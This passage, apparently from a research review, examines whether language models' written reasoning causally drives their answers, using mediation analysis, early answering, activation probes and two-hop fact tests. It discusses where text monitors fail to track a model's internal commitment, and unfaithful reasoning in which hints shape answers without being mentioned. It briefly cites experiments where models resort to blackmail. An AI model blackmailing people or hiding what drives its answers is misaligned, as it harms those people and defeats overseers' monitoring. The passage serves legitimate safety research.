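| Parallel | Northwest-southeast | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| At right angles | Northwest-southeast | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The two models do equally well on the original prompt. To tell them apart, write A and B for the original facts, A′ and B′ for the changed ones, and Y for the rate, and compute the interaction:

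Y(A, B) − Y(A′, B) − Y(A, B′) + Y(A′, B′)

This comes to 1.80 for the first model and 0 for the second. In the first model, changing either fact reverses the answer and changing both restores it, which a model that used only one of the facts couldn't do.

Reconciling needs a slightly different test, because independent pieces of evidence add up in log odds and each can move the answer without any interaction on that scale. The answer should still depend on both documents, but it would also do so if the model followed the guidebook in half of its runs and the notice in the other half, without weighing them. The experimenter can detect this by changing something that ought to affect a document's weight. If the notice is now dated five years before the guidebook, a model that weighs the two should rely on the notice less, while a model that picks at random will follow it just as often.

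The next step is to repeat the test with the model answering immediately, without writing any reasoning first. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design, in which models diagnose thyroid disease with or without one attribute of the patient in the prompt, and with or without reasoning text. The paper treats the text as necessary for an answer if the model gives that answer less than 1 percent of the time without it. In the street example, an interaction that appears only when the model writes would show that the model needed to write. If the interaction appears either way, it takes another measurement to find out whether the text contributed.

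### Splitting the effect

Causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, divides the effect of a cause into the part that runs through an intermediate variable and the part that doesn't. Here the cause is changing the information in the prompt from *a* to *a*′, and the intermediate variable is the reasoning text. T(*a*) is the text the model writes when the prompt contains *a*, and Y(*a*, T) is the rate at which the model gives a particular answer when the prompt contains *a* and the text is T. The model's wording varies from run to run, so each rate is an average over many texts.

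Total effect = Y(*a*′, T(*a*′)) − Y(*a*, T(*a*))

Direct effect = Y(*a*′, T(*a*)) − Y(*a*, T(*a*))

Remainder carried by the text = Y(*a*′, T(*a*′)) − Y(*a*′, T(*a*))

The direct effect and the remainder add up to the total effect. To measure Y(*a*′, T(*a*)), the experimenter puts the changed information in the prompt, pastes in text the model wrote under the original information, and has the model answer.

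Suppose the guidebook always lists the hotel as open, while the notice reports it open (*a*) or closed (*a*′). Y is the rate at which the model recommends a different hotel. These numbers are invented:

| | Text written when the notice said "open" | Text written when the notice said "closed" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice says "open" | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Notice says "closed" | 0.25 | 0.80 |

When the notice and the text both change, the rate rises from 0.10 to 0.80, a total effect of 0.70. When only the notice changes, the rate rises to 0.25, so the direct effect is 0.15 and the effect through the text is the remaining 0.55.

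Another way to estimate the text's contribution is to change only the text. This raises the rate from 0.10 to 0.70, which suggests that the text contributes 0.60. The two estimates differ because the effects of the notice and the text partly overlap. A "closed" notice adds 0.15 when the text favours the original hotel, but only 0.10 when the text already favours another one. The overlap of 0.05 can't be attributed to either alone, and the two formulas assign it differently. It is best to report both estimates, because the gap can be much larger. If a model followed the text only when it agreed with the notice, changing the text alone would have no effect, even though the remainder might still be 0.55.

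The total effect is a lower bound on the share of runs in which the information determined the answer. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, imagine a model that guesses among four options, so it picks each one 25 percent of the time. With a hint in the prompt, it follows the hint in 80 percent of runs and guesses in the rest, which raises the rate of the hinted answer to 85 percent. The total effect is 60 percentage points, although the hint determined the answer in 80 percent of runs. The bound gets closer to the true share as the starting rate approaches zero.

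Estimating any of these rates takes many samples. With 30 runs per cell, the standard error of the 0.15 direct effect would be almost 0.10, too large to rule out zero. Even with 1,000 runs per cell, the 0.05 gap between the two estimates of the text's effect would be only about twice its standard error. Researchers also tend to keep prompts with large measured effects, which favours prompts where chance inflated the effect. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by using one part of the samples to choose prompts and the rest to measure the effect.

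### What the views predict

| Test | The writing integrates | The writing narrates | Behaviour is what counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vary both facts, with reasoning text | Answer depends on both | Answer depends on both if a hidden process integrated them | Answer should depend on both, however the user asks |
| Vary both facts, without reasoning text | Dependence weakens or disappears | Dependence remains | Either result; a difference shows where the model has the belief |
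| Change only the information | Small change | Nearly the full change | No commitment |
| Change only the text, before it states an answer | Nearly the full change | Small change | No commitment |

The first row matters most when a model settles its answer early, which experimenters can detect by cutting the reasoning short and asking for the answer at once. Even an answer settled before the model writes a word may come from integration. One model may settle early because it compared the guidebook and the notice in its activations, and another because it always follows the last document. Only the first has reconciled anything, but both settle equally early. Changing the date of the notice or the order of the documents would distinguish the two models. A late answer doesn't prove integration either, since a model's answer can keep changing over a page of reasoning and still end up following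 the last document.

Measurements inside the network leave the same ambiguity. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, replaced the activations at the positions of the reasoning text with activations from a run without reasoning, and measured how much less likely a reference answer became. They compared this with the effect of replacing activations at random other positions. On questions that require several facts, replacing the reasoning text's activations made no measurable extra difference in one small model, Qwen3-4B, and very little in several others. The researchers warn that a low score doesn't mean the model didn't reason, because it may have reasoned in activations unrelated to the text. The network may also have read the text in its early layers and moved the result elsewhere.

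### Text that the model didn't write

In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) used mediation analysis to study whether reasoning text is faithful, and were the first to do so as far as they knew. They wrote a slightly changed version of each question, for example asking whether Poseidon is similar to Neptune instead of the god Vulcan, and then paired each version with the reasoning for the other. On grade-school maths problems, changing only the reasoning text lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by 56 percentage points, and changing only the problem lowered it by 1. For GPT-4, the drops were 21 and 30 points. GPT-4 often judged the swapped-in steps to be wrong and went on to the correct answer, so its 21-point drop partly measures how well it catches errors.

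Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested how much the effect of reasoning text depends on who wrote it. In scenarios where models sometimes resort to blackmail, they inserted sentences into the reasoning that expressed, for example, doubt or ethical concerns. Sentences that the researchers wrote or took from other models or contexts had little effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences with similar meaning that the model itself produced at that point had a much larger effect, and sometimes eliminated the blackmail altogether. Tests that insert text from elsewhere can therefore underestimate how much a model's own reasoning text affects what it does.

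I expect this problem to be especially bad for reconciliation, because a reconciling passage usually names its sources. If the text cites a notice that the hotel is closed, but the prompt now contains a notice that it is open, any model that checks the text against the prompt will give the text less weight. The measured effect of the text will then be small, even if the model's own passage would have determined its answer. Changing details that the text rarely cites, such as the notice's layout, makes the mismatch less obvious.

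*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a method that leaves the reasoning text unchanged. It uses attention masks, which block some positions in the network from drawing on others, to compare the answers a model gives from the prompt alone, from the reasoning text alone, and from both. However, a model that has never run with part of its context blocked may behave oddly.

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, edited checklists and other structured steps that imply exactly one correct answer, such as a marking scheme whose items add up to a grade. On a fact-checking task, the twelve models they tested gave verdicts that matched their own checklists about 72 percent of the time on average, but the verdicts matched both before and after an edit only about 49 percent of the time. Some of these failures were calculation errors, and most of the problem disappeared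 when a tool worked out the result from the checklist. A model that doesn't follow edited text may therefore be trying to use it and making a mistake.

### Effects that the text carries without describing

Researchers can avoid the mismatch by studying hints that the text never mentions, since such text still reads naturally when the hint is removed. Zaman and Srivastava did this with three small models and measured the effect of changing only the text. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the text effect was reliably above zero for every model and dataset. The direct effect was generally larger when the prompt's metadata revealed the answer, and the text effect was generally larger when black squares marked it. For a bigger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, the text effect of the metadata hint was negative, so the text made the hinted answer less likely. Percentages only make sense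 when the direct and text effects have the same sign. The model that judged whether a text mentioned the hint made many mistakes, so some texts classed as not mentioning it may have done so.

Macar and colleagues traced how a hint's effect builds up over a text. They took 40 texts in which a model had adopted a wrong hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first sentence of each into a prompt without the hint, then the first two, and so on, and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times from each point. As they included more sentences, the share of runs that ended in the hinted answer usually rose gradually rather than jumping at any one sentence. The hint seemed to bias many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. Across their full set of texts, the word "Wait" appeared 30 percent less often when the model had seen a hint.

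The kind of misleading information seems to affect the timing. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) applied the same procedure to 40 medical cases. The wrong answer typically reached a rate of one half about a third of the way through the text when the misleading cue was fabricated clinical evidence, and nearly three quarters of the way through when it was a bare assertion of the answer. The study did not compare these texts with ones written without a misleading cue, so the late rise may partly reflect when models normally settle on an answer.

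In the thyroid experiments, Bürger and colleagues took more care than most to hold the text constant. Pasting the old words into a new prompt isn't enough, because the network computes fresh activations as it processes them and can use the changed information. They therefore froze the activations too. They measured at the earliest point after which the model's answer no longer changed, because near the start the model hasn't computed enough to reach the answer, and by the end the text usually states it. A stated answer can greatly distort such results. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that removing just the answer line from worked maths solutions made a model with 3 billion parameters almost 20 times less sensitive to changes near the end.

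The two attributes tested were the patient's sex and whether there was a query about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. The direct effect was about 7 percent of the total effect for sex and 14 percent for the thyroxine query. When the words were fixed but the activations were not, these shares rose to 8 and 22 percent, so some of the thyroxine query's influence came through hidden computation over unchanged words. Most of the influence still depended on what the model wrote, although the texts almost never used either attribute as a reason. The figures are from one small model, Qwen3-8B, and about a dozen patients per attribute, with 1,000 texts for each patient.

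The omission may be harmless, since normal laboratory values can differ between men and women and a model might apply the right range without explaining why. But the same pattern could occur in the hotel case if an official letterhead made the model trust the notice. The model might then list fewer of the guidebook's merits without mentioning the letterhead, and a mediation test would correctly find that the letterhead's effect ran through the text.

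## Whether the answer is fixed before the reasoning is written

The simplest way to find out when a model settles on an answer is to interrupt it. Suppose a model is comparing the guidebook with the notice that the hotel has closed. An experimenter can stop it after the first sentence and make it name a hotel, then do the same after each later sentence. If it names the same hotel every time, nothing in the text changed the recommendation. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, by Lanham and colleagues, proposed this test, called early answering, when reasoning text was usually a few sentences long.

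### Cutting the text short

Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 pieces of reasoning text per question, averaging four sentences each, and cut each one off at every sentence boundary, including before the first sentence. After each cut, they asked for the model's most likely answer and checked whether it matched its answer after the full text.

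If *m*(*s*) is the share of matches when the model sees a fraction *s* of its text, the test's summary score is the area over that curve:

∫₀¹ (1 − *m*(*s*)) d*s*

This score is the average rate at which the early answers differ from the final one. A score of 0 means the model would have given its final answer without writing any reasoning.

| Questions | Score, text cut short | Score, mistake inserted | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
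| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic, from civil service exams) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
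| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning text changed the model's answer less than 10 percent of the time on the three science question sets, but more than 60 percent of the time on AQuA. The model already got most of the science questions right without reasoning, so there were few wrong answers for it to correct.

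Reasoning changed many answers on LogiQA but raised accuracy by only one percentage point, and on HellaSwag it lowered accuracy by almost five points. Reasoning text can therefore determine an answer without improving it. Similarly, a passage that weighs two documents might determine which one the model follows but not make it follow the right one more often.

In a second test, another model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. One problem asked what percentage of a fictional people own at least four televisions, given that 30 percent own at least one and 24 percent of those own four or more. The rewritten sentence changed 24 percent to 20, so the model calculated 6 percent, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67 percent instead of the correct 7.2. The two tests ranked the question sets almost identically.

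The remaining tests checked whether the text might help for reasons other than its meaning. Accuracy barely changed when another model, which hadn't seen the question, reworded the text, which suggests that the exact wording didn't carry hidden information. When dots replaced the text, the model was no more accurate than when it answered immediately, so the extra computation alone didn't explain the benefit. Lanham and colleagues had no independent way to find out how the model reached its answers, and they presented each test as ruling out one kind of failure.

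### Larger models

A more capable model should need its reasoning text less often. Lanham and colleagues tested this by comparing the answers that models of different sizes gave with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight question sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter one. They also had models add up lists of numbers of different lengths, and the answers changed less with larger models and shorter lists.

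Later work complicated this finding. A weak model that favours option A will pick A with or without reasoning, so its answer will appear to be fixed before the reasoning is written. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) reports that when Bentham and colleagues corrected for such preferences in 2024, much of the apparent unfaithfulness of small models disappeared, and the corrected measure closely tracked accuracy.

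Xin then tested 25 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on a task with many steps that each depend on the one before. The prompt gives the positions of four letters in four boxes and a list of swaps, and the model writes out the whole arrangement after each swap. The largest models solved nearly all problems with 24 swaps this way, but when the models had to answer without writing out the steps, none of them, at up to 14 billion parameters, beat chance on problems with four or more swaps.

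Xin replaced one of the written arrangements with a wrong one and let the model continue. The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, carried the wrong arrangement through to their answer 16 to 18 percent of the time, and the 14-billion-parameter models did so 97 to 100 percent of the time. Small models often lose track even without an edit, which makes the edit's effect hard to trace, but the trend remained when Xin counted only problems the model had tracked correctly up to the edit.

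The edit also created a conflict, because the starting positions and the swaps, still in the prompt, together contradicted the altered line. Yet no model returned to the true arrangement more than 6 percent of the time. The worked examples in the prompt showed only how to write one arrangement after another, without checking, so a model prompted to check its steps might have caught more of the errors, as GPT-4 often did when Paul and colleagues replaced its reasoning.

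So larger models seem to settle on an answer earlier when they can answer a question without writing out their reasoning, and to follow their written reasoning more closely when they can't. Given the argument from depth, we would expect both effects.

### Comparing the text with the activations

Early answering shows what answer a model would give if interrupted, but not whether someone reading the text could have known that answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured both in two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They used MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps.

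They predicted the model's final answer from each partial text using a probe trained on the activations, a forced answer (as in early answering), and a monitor. The monitor was a separate model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, that read the text so far and named the option the reasoning model seemed to have chosen. They instructed the monitor not to solve the question itself and to make no prediction if the text showed no clear preference.

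An ordinary probe, which reads the activations at a single token, predicted R1's MMLU answers with 32 percent accuracy, little better than chance. A probe that pools activations from the whole text so far reached 88 percent, averaged over all positions. The same kind of probe trained on random labels reached only 28 percent, so the pooling probe's accuracy came from information in the activations rather than from learning to solve the questions itself.

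On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor took much longer to catch up. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's accuracy over the course of the text and took the average difference in slope:

| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
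| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A value near 0 means that the model's internal commitment and its written commitment grew at the same rate. It doesn't measure how much earlier the model settled on an answer, since a monitor that lagged behind the probe by a constant amount would also score 0. The contrast between easy and hard questions is very large for R1 but much weaker for GPT-OSS, so difficulty alone doesn't determine how closely the text tracks the model's internal commitment.

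Some of the MMLU gap comes from the monitor's instructions. If a text goes through all four options before choosing one, a monitor that must wait for a clear preference will give no prediction until the end. A human reader would have much the same difficulty. The probe was trained only on MMLU questions and was less accurate on GPQA-Diamond, at 68 percent, which could make R1 look less settled on hard questions than it was. Forced answers need no training and show the same contrast, so this bias is probably small.

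More generally, a model may not use the information that a probe can detect. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, trained probes that could tell from a small model's activations whether a column of a sum produced a carry. Dalton then changed the activations to flip the carry, which should have changed one digit of the answer in a predictable way. The better of two methods produced the predicted answer in at most one in eight pairs of sums, and the other never did. The interventions may have been poorly targeted, but the result is a reason to trust the probe in *Reasoning Theater* mostly where the forced answers agree with it.

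### Reconsiderations in the text

Reasoning models often write phrases like "wait" or "let me reconsider", and a passage that reconciles two sources may depend on one. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini label every step where the text showed backtracking, reconsideration or a sudden realisation. They then classed a trace, the full reasoning text for one question, as confident if the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90 percent from beginning to end. Of R1's 522 MMLU traces, 215 were confident.

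R1's confident traces contained 0.020 such turns per step, and its other traces contained 0.045. GPT-OSS's rates were higher, at 0.053 and 0.096. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the turns mostly reflect real uncertainty. That seems right on average, but exceptions are fairly common. R1's overall rate was 0.038 turns per step, which implies that roughly one turn in seven occurred in a confident trace. In those cases the model wrote that it was reconsidering while the probe's reading of its answer hardly changed.

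One of R1's traces shows a conflict being resolved in the text and the activations at about the same time. The question was what "print tuple[0]" outputs in Python 3 when the tuple's first item is "abcd". This line prints the item in Python 2 but is an error in Python 3, because "print" needs parentheses there. From the start, the probe's prediction was option B, the Python 2 answer, and its confidence rose to 90 percent as the text went through the options. At step 38, the text moved on to Python 3 and mentioned a difference between the versions. The text and the probe's prediction then both moved away from B.

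From the beginning, the prompt specified Python 3 and the weights held the rules for both versions, which was all R1 needed for the correction. Like Egan's friend with the power cut, R1 had information it was not using, and writing about the versions may have led it to apply the right rule.

By contrast, on a question about what the phrase "New World Order" meant, the probe was over 90 percent confident in one option before the reasoning began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times without any change in the probe's confidence. A reader would have seen deliberation in both texts.

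The model could have changed its answer internally before writing about Python 3, so the Python trace doesn't establish that the writing caused the shift. Boppana and colleagues looked for a consistent order between internal shifts and written reconsiderations and found none. In R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe as in stretches without one, so the internal change seemed to come first. This didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the written reconsideration sometimes seemed to come first, and the results changed substantially with the window size and the size of the shift. A more informative test would be to stop R1 just before step 38, steer the text away from Python versions, and see how often the model still corrects itself.

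### Where in the text the answer settles

Modern reasoning text can run to thousands of tokens, so researchers can locate the point where the answer becomes fixed more precisely than Lanham and colleagues could with four sentences. In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) interrupted Qwen3.5-9B, a reasoning model with 9 billion parameters, every 2,048 tokens and forced it to answer. Lorup counted an answer as fixed from the first interruption after which every forced answer matched the final one. In half of 3,551 traces, this happened within the first 36 percent of the reasoning. The share of all reasoning tokens that came after the answer was fixed was 54 percent on a set of hard problems and 64 percent on a broader set.

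Other estimates are close to these. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) found that five reasoning models wrote 41 to 52 percent of their tokens after first reaching their final answer. *Settle* (2026) reports that 84 to 88 percent of traces on a standard set of 500 competition maths problems reached a correct answer early and kept it. The typical settling point in those traces was 19 to 32 percent of the way through.

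Readers would usually think the answer was fixed much later than this. Lorup also searched the reasoning for explicit statements such as "the answer is", and took the first one after which all such statements agreed with the final answer. Only 5 to 11 percent of the tokens came after it. Settling early also didn't mean the answer was right. When Qwen3.5-9B answered incorrectly, 59 percent of its reasoning came after the answer was fixed.

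After a reasoning model first states a possible answer, the rest of its text mostly repeats or checks that answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what eight reasoning models wrote after their first answer to maths problems. Over 90 percent of the passages between one stated answer and the next left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2 percent corrected a mistake. The text after the first answer took up 17 to 48 percent of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The first answer came later on harder problem sets.

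An answer that is fixed early in the text may still have depended on the text written before it. Qwen3.5-9B wrote about 5,100 tokens on average before its answer was fixed, which is enough for a very long chain of dependent steps. In *Reasoning Theater*'s MMLU results, by contrast, the answer was often readable before the model had written anything.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) separated the two cases by dropping every question that a model answered correctly without reasoning. In the remaining traces, the final answer usually became likely all at once. With gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of GPT-OSS 120B, the sentence that raised confidence the most typically had 4.6 times the effect of the next best. Before that sentence, the model often had no clear answer. In many traces it would have given one or more other answers with some confidence,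 and these traces were more than twice as long as the others.

The position of the decisive sentence depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the questions. Google's Gemma 4 reached it after 13 to 23 percent of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent. Because position is measured as a share of total length, a verbose model will appear to settle earlier than a terse one that needs the same amount of working. Lorup's Concise-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained to reason more briefly, settled at 56 percent, compared with 36 percent for the original, although it wrote slightly less before that point.

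Scalena and colleagues also changed a fifth of the numbers either before or after the decisive sentence in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. The answer stayed the same in 95 percent of runs when the changes came after that sentence, compared with 61 percent when they came before it. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the model still had the intact earlier reasoning when the later numbers were changed, but had only the damaged text when the earlier ones were. The later text could therefore look useless simply because the earlier text was enough to produce the answer.

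### Early answers that are only placeholders

A model forced to answer will give an answer even if it hasn't settled on one. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, interrupted maths traces and asked for the answer in two different wordings. The two wordings got different answers 54 percent of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning, and 16 percent of the time in the final third.

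Repeating the question doesn't solve this. In one problem, the model answered 37 at ten interruptions in a row before reaching the correct answer, 46. In 736 of 1,500 traces from one model, it gave the same answer three times in a row and later abandoned it. Of those traces, 84 percent ended with the correct answer. Mo and colleagues had two people label 134 cases in which repeated answers matched but were wrong. The model had settled on the wrong answer in only a quarter of them. In more than half, it hadn't yet reached a conclusion, and the rest were formatting problems.

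The possibility of placeholder answers casts more doubt on apparent changes of mind than on early agreement with the final answer. If a model gives 37 when interrupted and 46 at the end, the 37 may have been a placeholder, so the text might not have overturned an earlier conclusion. But a placeholder will rarely match the final answer to an open-ended maths problem, and it is even less likely to keep matching at every later interruption. A match on a multiple-choice question is weaker evidence, because a random guess among four options matches a quarter of the time.

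Lorup's settling point can be found only in hindsight. An answer that never changed after the first third of a trace might have changed if the model had written something else. When Lorup stopped Qwen3.5-9B as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed, accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points on the hard problems and 2.4 on the broader set. Many of these answers therefore weren't yet fixed, so the reasoning after them wasn't post-hoc in Lanham and colleagues' sense.

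### A token limit that nearly reversed a result

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, studied the question of whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The question needs very little reasoning, since they have to drive for the car to be there. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in 10.

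The model presumably has the information that a car must be at a car wash to get washed, but it doesn't combine this with the question. It answers as if the question were about how best to travel 100 metres. Telling it that the car was parked in the driveway didn't help. One reasoning trace compared walking speed, weather and effort, and briefly mentioned that the car might already be near the car wash, without settling where the car was.

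In Jo's first experiment, reasoning seemed to reduce the error. Under five sets of instructions, the model wrongly recommended walking in 45 to 95 percent of runs when it reasoned first. But Jo had limited each run to 1,024 tokens. Thirty-five of the reasoning runs gave no recommendation, and when Jo read them, she found that 31 had hit the limit mid-reasoning. The analysis had counted these runs as not making the mistake. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, no run was cut off, and the rate of wrong answers was 85 to 100 percent, almost the same as without reasoning.

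Published reasoning that looks decisive could therefore owe its effect to how an experimenter handled unfinished traces. Larger limits don't remove the problem on harder questions. In Lorup's study, Qwen3.5-9B and Concise-9B were about equally accurate on the hard problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens. When Lorup let the unfinished traces continue to 80,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-9B solved 25 more of the 1,276 problems than Concise-9B, so some of the text that a shorter limit would cut off was still changing answers.

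### Early answers and conflicting information

Most of these experiments used maths and exam questions, which rarely involve conflicting sources. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) comes closer by studying words with two competing readings. In ordinary conversation, "some guests left" suggests that not all of them did, but in logic it is also true if everyone left. When forced to answer after 128 tokens of reasoning, the model EXAONE-Deep followed the conversational reading in 61.5 percent of cases, but by the end of its reasoning it did so in only 17.9 percent. Nemotron-Nano-9B's rate fell from 64.1 to 11.5 percent.

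The early figures may include placeholder answers. However, most of the models also chose the conversational reading far less often after full reasoning than with none, and that comparison doesn't rely on interrupting the reasoning. The choice therefore can't have been fixed beforehand in all those cases. Researchers would have to edit the reasoning text to find out whether its content changed the choice or whether writing the same amount of any text would have done so.

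Linzmayer and Elhadad found something similar in medical questions with a misleading cue. In the traces where the model resisted the cue, it dropped the false information while writing the reasoning. The probability of the wrong answer fell over the course of the trace, earlier when the cue was fabricated clinical evidence and later when it was a bare assertion of the answer.

Models thus often have an answer before they write any reasoning on easy recall questions, and much less often on questions that need many steps, though the difference varies by model. A recall question may need no integration, since a single stored fact answers it. But an answer that is present before the first word may still come from silent integration, so the difference doesn't show that integration happens only on the multi-step questions.

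To tell these apart, an experimenter could interrupt the model at each sentence, as Lanham and colleagues did, and also vary the information in the prompt. In the made-up street example, this means running the factorial test at every interruption. The results would show when the answer starts to depend on both the street's relation to the railroad and the railroad's direction, whereas the experiments above show when an answer stops changing. If the interaction between the two facts is already large before the first word of reasoning, the model combined them silently. If it is near zero until the sentence that puts them together and then jumps, the model probably combined them by writing that sentence, even if it had been giving the right answer by luck from the start.

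## Whether models combine stored facts without writing them down

Answering the question "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" requires two facts, that Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws* and that he was born in 1946. Researchers call this a two-hop question, with one hop for each fact. Spielberg is the linking entity, meaning the answer to the first hop and the subject of the second, and the question never names him. A model that reasons in writing will usually name him before answering. If an experimenter turns reasoning off and accepts only an immediate answer, the model has to identify him in its activations, unless it has memorised the answer to the whole question.

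Two-hop questions are the simplest test of whether a model can combine stored facts. The model has to retrieve each fact from its weights before it can use them together, whereas in the example of the made-up street, both facts were in the prompt.

### The compositionality gap

Models often answer both component questions correctly but fail the two-hop question that combines them. Press and colleagues named this the compositionality gap in 2023. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap persisted in models of up to 175 billion parameters. Such a model is like the football fan who knows about the rain but hasn't worked out that the game is off.

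A right answer doesn't prove that the model combined facts. An encyclopaedia article about Spielberg will mention both *Jaws* and his birth year, 1946, so a model could learn to associate the film with the year directly. Karmim and colleagues point out that even studies that filter out obvious shortcuts haven't controlled for which facts appeared together in the training text.

### ImplicitHop

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) compared how well models combine facts from their weights with how well they combine facts from the prompt. They drew chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, a public database, using relations that have a single answer, such as director, father and birth year. They discarded any chain in which Wikidata directly linked two entities that weren't neighbours in the chain, and kept 200 chains of each length. Three large open-weight models, DeepSeek,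 Kimi and Nemotron, then answered questions about the chains with reasoning off.

To test whether the model could combine facts from memory, the researchers used a chain only if the model could answer a separate question about each of its facts. To test whether it could combine facts from the prompt, they stated the facts there and gave every entity an invented name so that the model couldn't rely on memory. They also mixed in 16 decoy chains with the same relations.

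With the facts in the prompt, all three models answered every two-hop question and at least 94 percent of three-hop questions correctly. From memory, they correctly answered 37 to 64 percent of two-hop questions and no more than 12 percent of four-hop questions. A four-hop question requires three joins between facts. If each join succeeded independently at the best model's two-hop rate, that model would answer 0.64³, or 26 percent, of four-hop questions correctly. The models answered less than half that share, so later joins seem to fail more often than the first.

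The models can also combine only a limited number of facts from the prompt. Kimi, the best of the three, fell from 99 percent at three hops to 81 percent at four and 29 percent at six. DeepSeek fell to chance by five hops and Nemotron by six.

These results suggest that reasoning text could itself combine facts, although Detkov and colleagues didn't test this. Writing down a remembered fact puts it in the context, where models combine facts well, instead of leaving it only in the weights, where they combine facts poorly. Once a model has written that Spielberg directed *Jaws*, every later forward pass has his name in its input, so the model only has to find his birth year, a one-hop question it can already answer. If this inference is right, writing can do the combining even when there are only two facts, whereas the argument from depth applied only to tasks with more dependent steps than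 a model's layers can fit.

However, models sometimes fail to combine facts even when the prompt contains them. In a second test, Detkov and colleagues gave 15 open models a random network of 50 to 60 nodes as a list of connections. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could name a neighbour of a given node 99 to 100 percent of the time, but a node exactly two steps away only 9 to 40 percent of the time. Nodes averaged about three connections each, so a random guess would be right roughly one time in seven on the two-step question, and the weakest scores were no better than that.

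The network question is harder than a Wikidata chain because each node has several neighbours, while a Wikidata relation leads to only one answer. The model also has to exclude any node two steps away that can be reached in one. A model that only lists the facts it remembers may therefore gain less from writing than one that also writes down how they are linked.

The models answered 36 to 71 percent of six-hop questions correctly when the prompt gave the facts under their real names, which let them use both the prompt and memory. They answered 4 to 29 percent correctly from the prompt alone and 2 to 6 percent from memory alone. Memory and the prompt may support each other in long chains. The real names may also have made guessing easier, since the start and end of a chain often share a country or a period.

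### Why a model can know both facts and not join them

To answer the *Jaws* question without writing out the steps, a network has to identify Spielberg and then look up his birth year in the remaining layers. If it identifies him too late, the layers that could have supplied the year may already have run. Biran and colleagues gave this explanation in their 2024 paper *Hopping Too Late*.

A network can also identify the linking entity in time and fail to use it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on made-up entities and relations, so they knew everything it had seen. The training data contained every fact on its own. It also contained two-hop questions, but only ones built from one group of the facts. The researchers then tested the network on new two-hop questions:

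| First fact | Second fact | Result on new questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the group used in two-hop training | From the group used in two-hop training | Perfect after long training |
| Seen only on its own | From the group used in two-hop training | Improves later in training |
| From the group used in two-hop training | Seen only on its own | Stays near chance |
| Seen only on its own | Seen only on its own | Stays near chance |

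The network failed whenever it had seen the second fact only on its own, so the problem was in the second hop. The linking entity was already readable from the activations by the fifth layer.

Zhang and colleagues trace the failure to what the upper layers learn from single facts. When the network answers a one-hop question, its lower layers find the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only turn it into a token. A linear function of the activations at layer 5 predicted the final layer's output almost perfectly for one-hop questions, but noticeably less well for two-hop ones. The upper layers are therefore trained to look up facts about an entity only when those facts appear in two-hop training.

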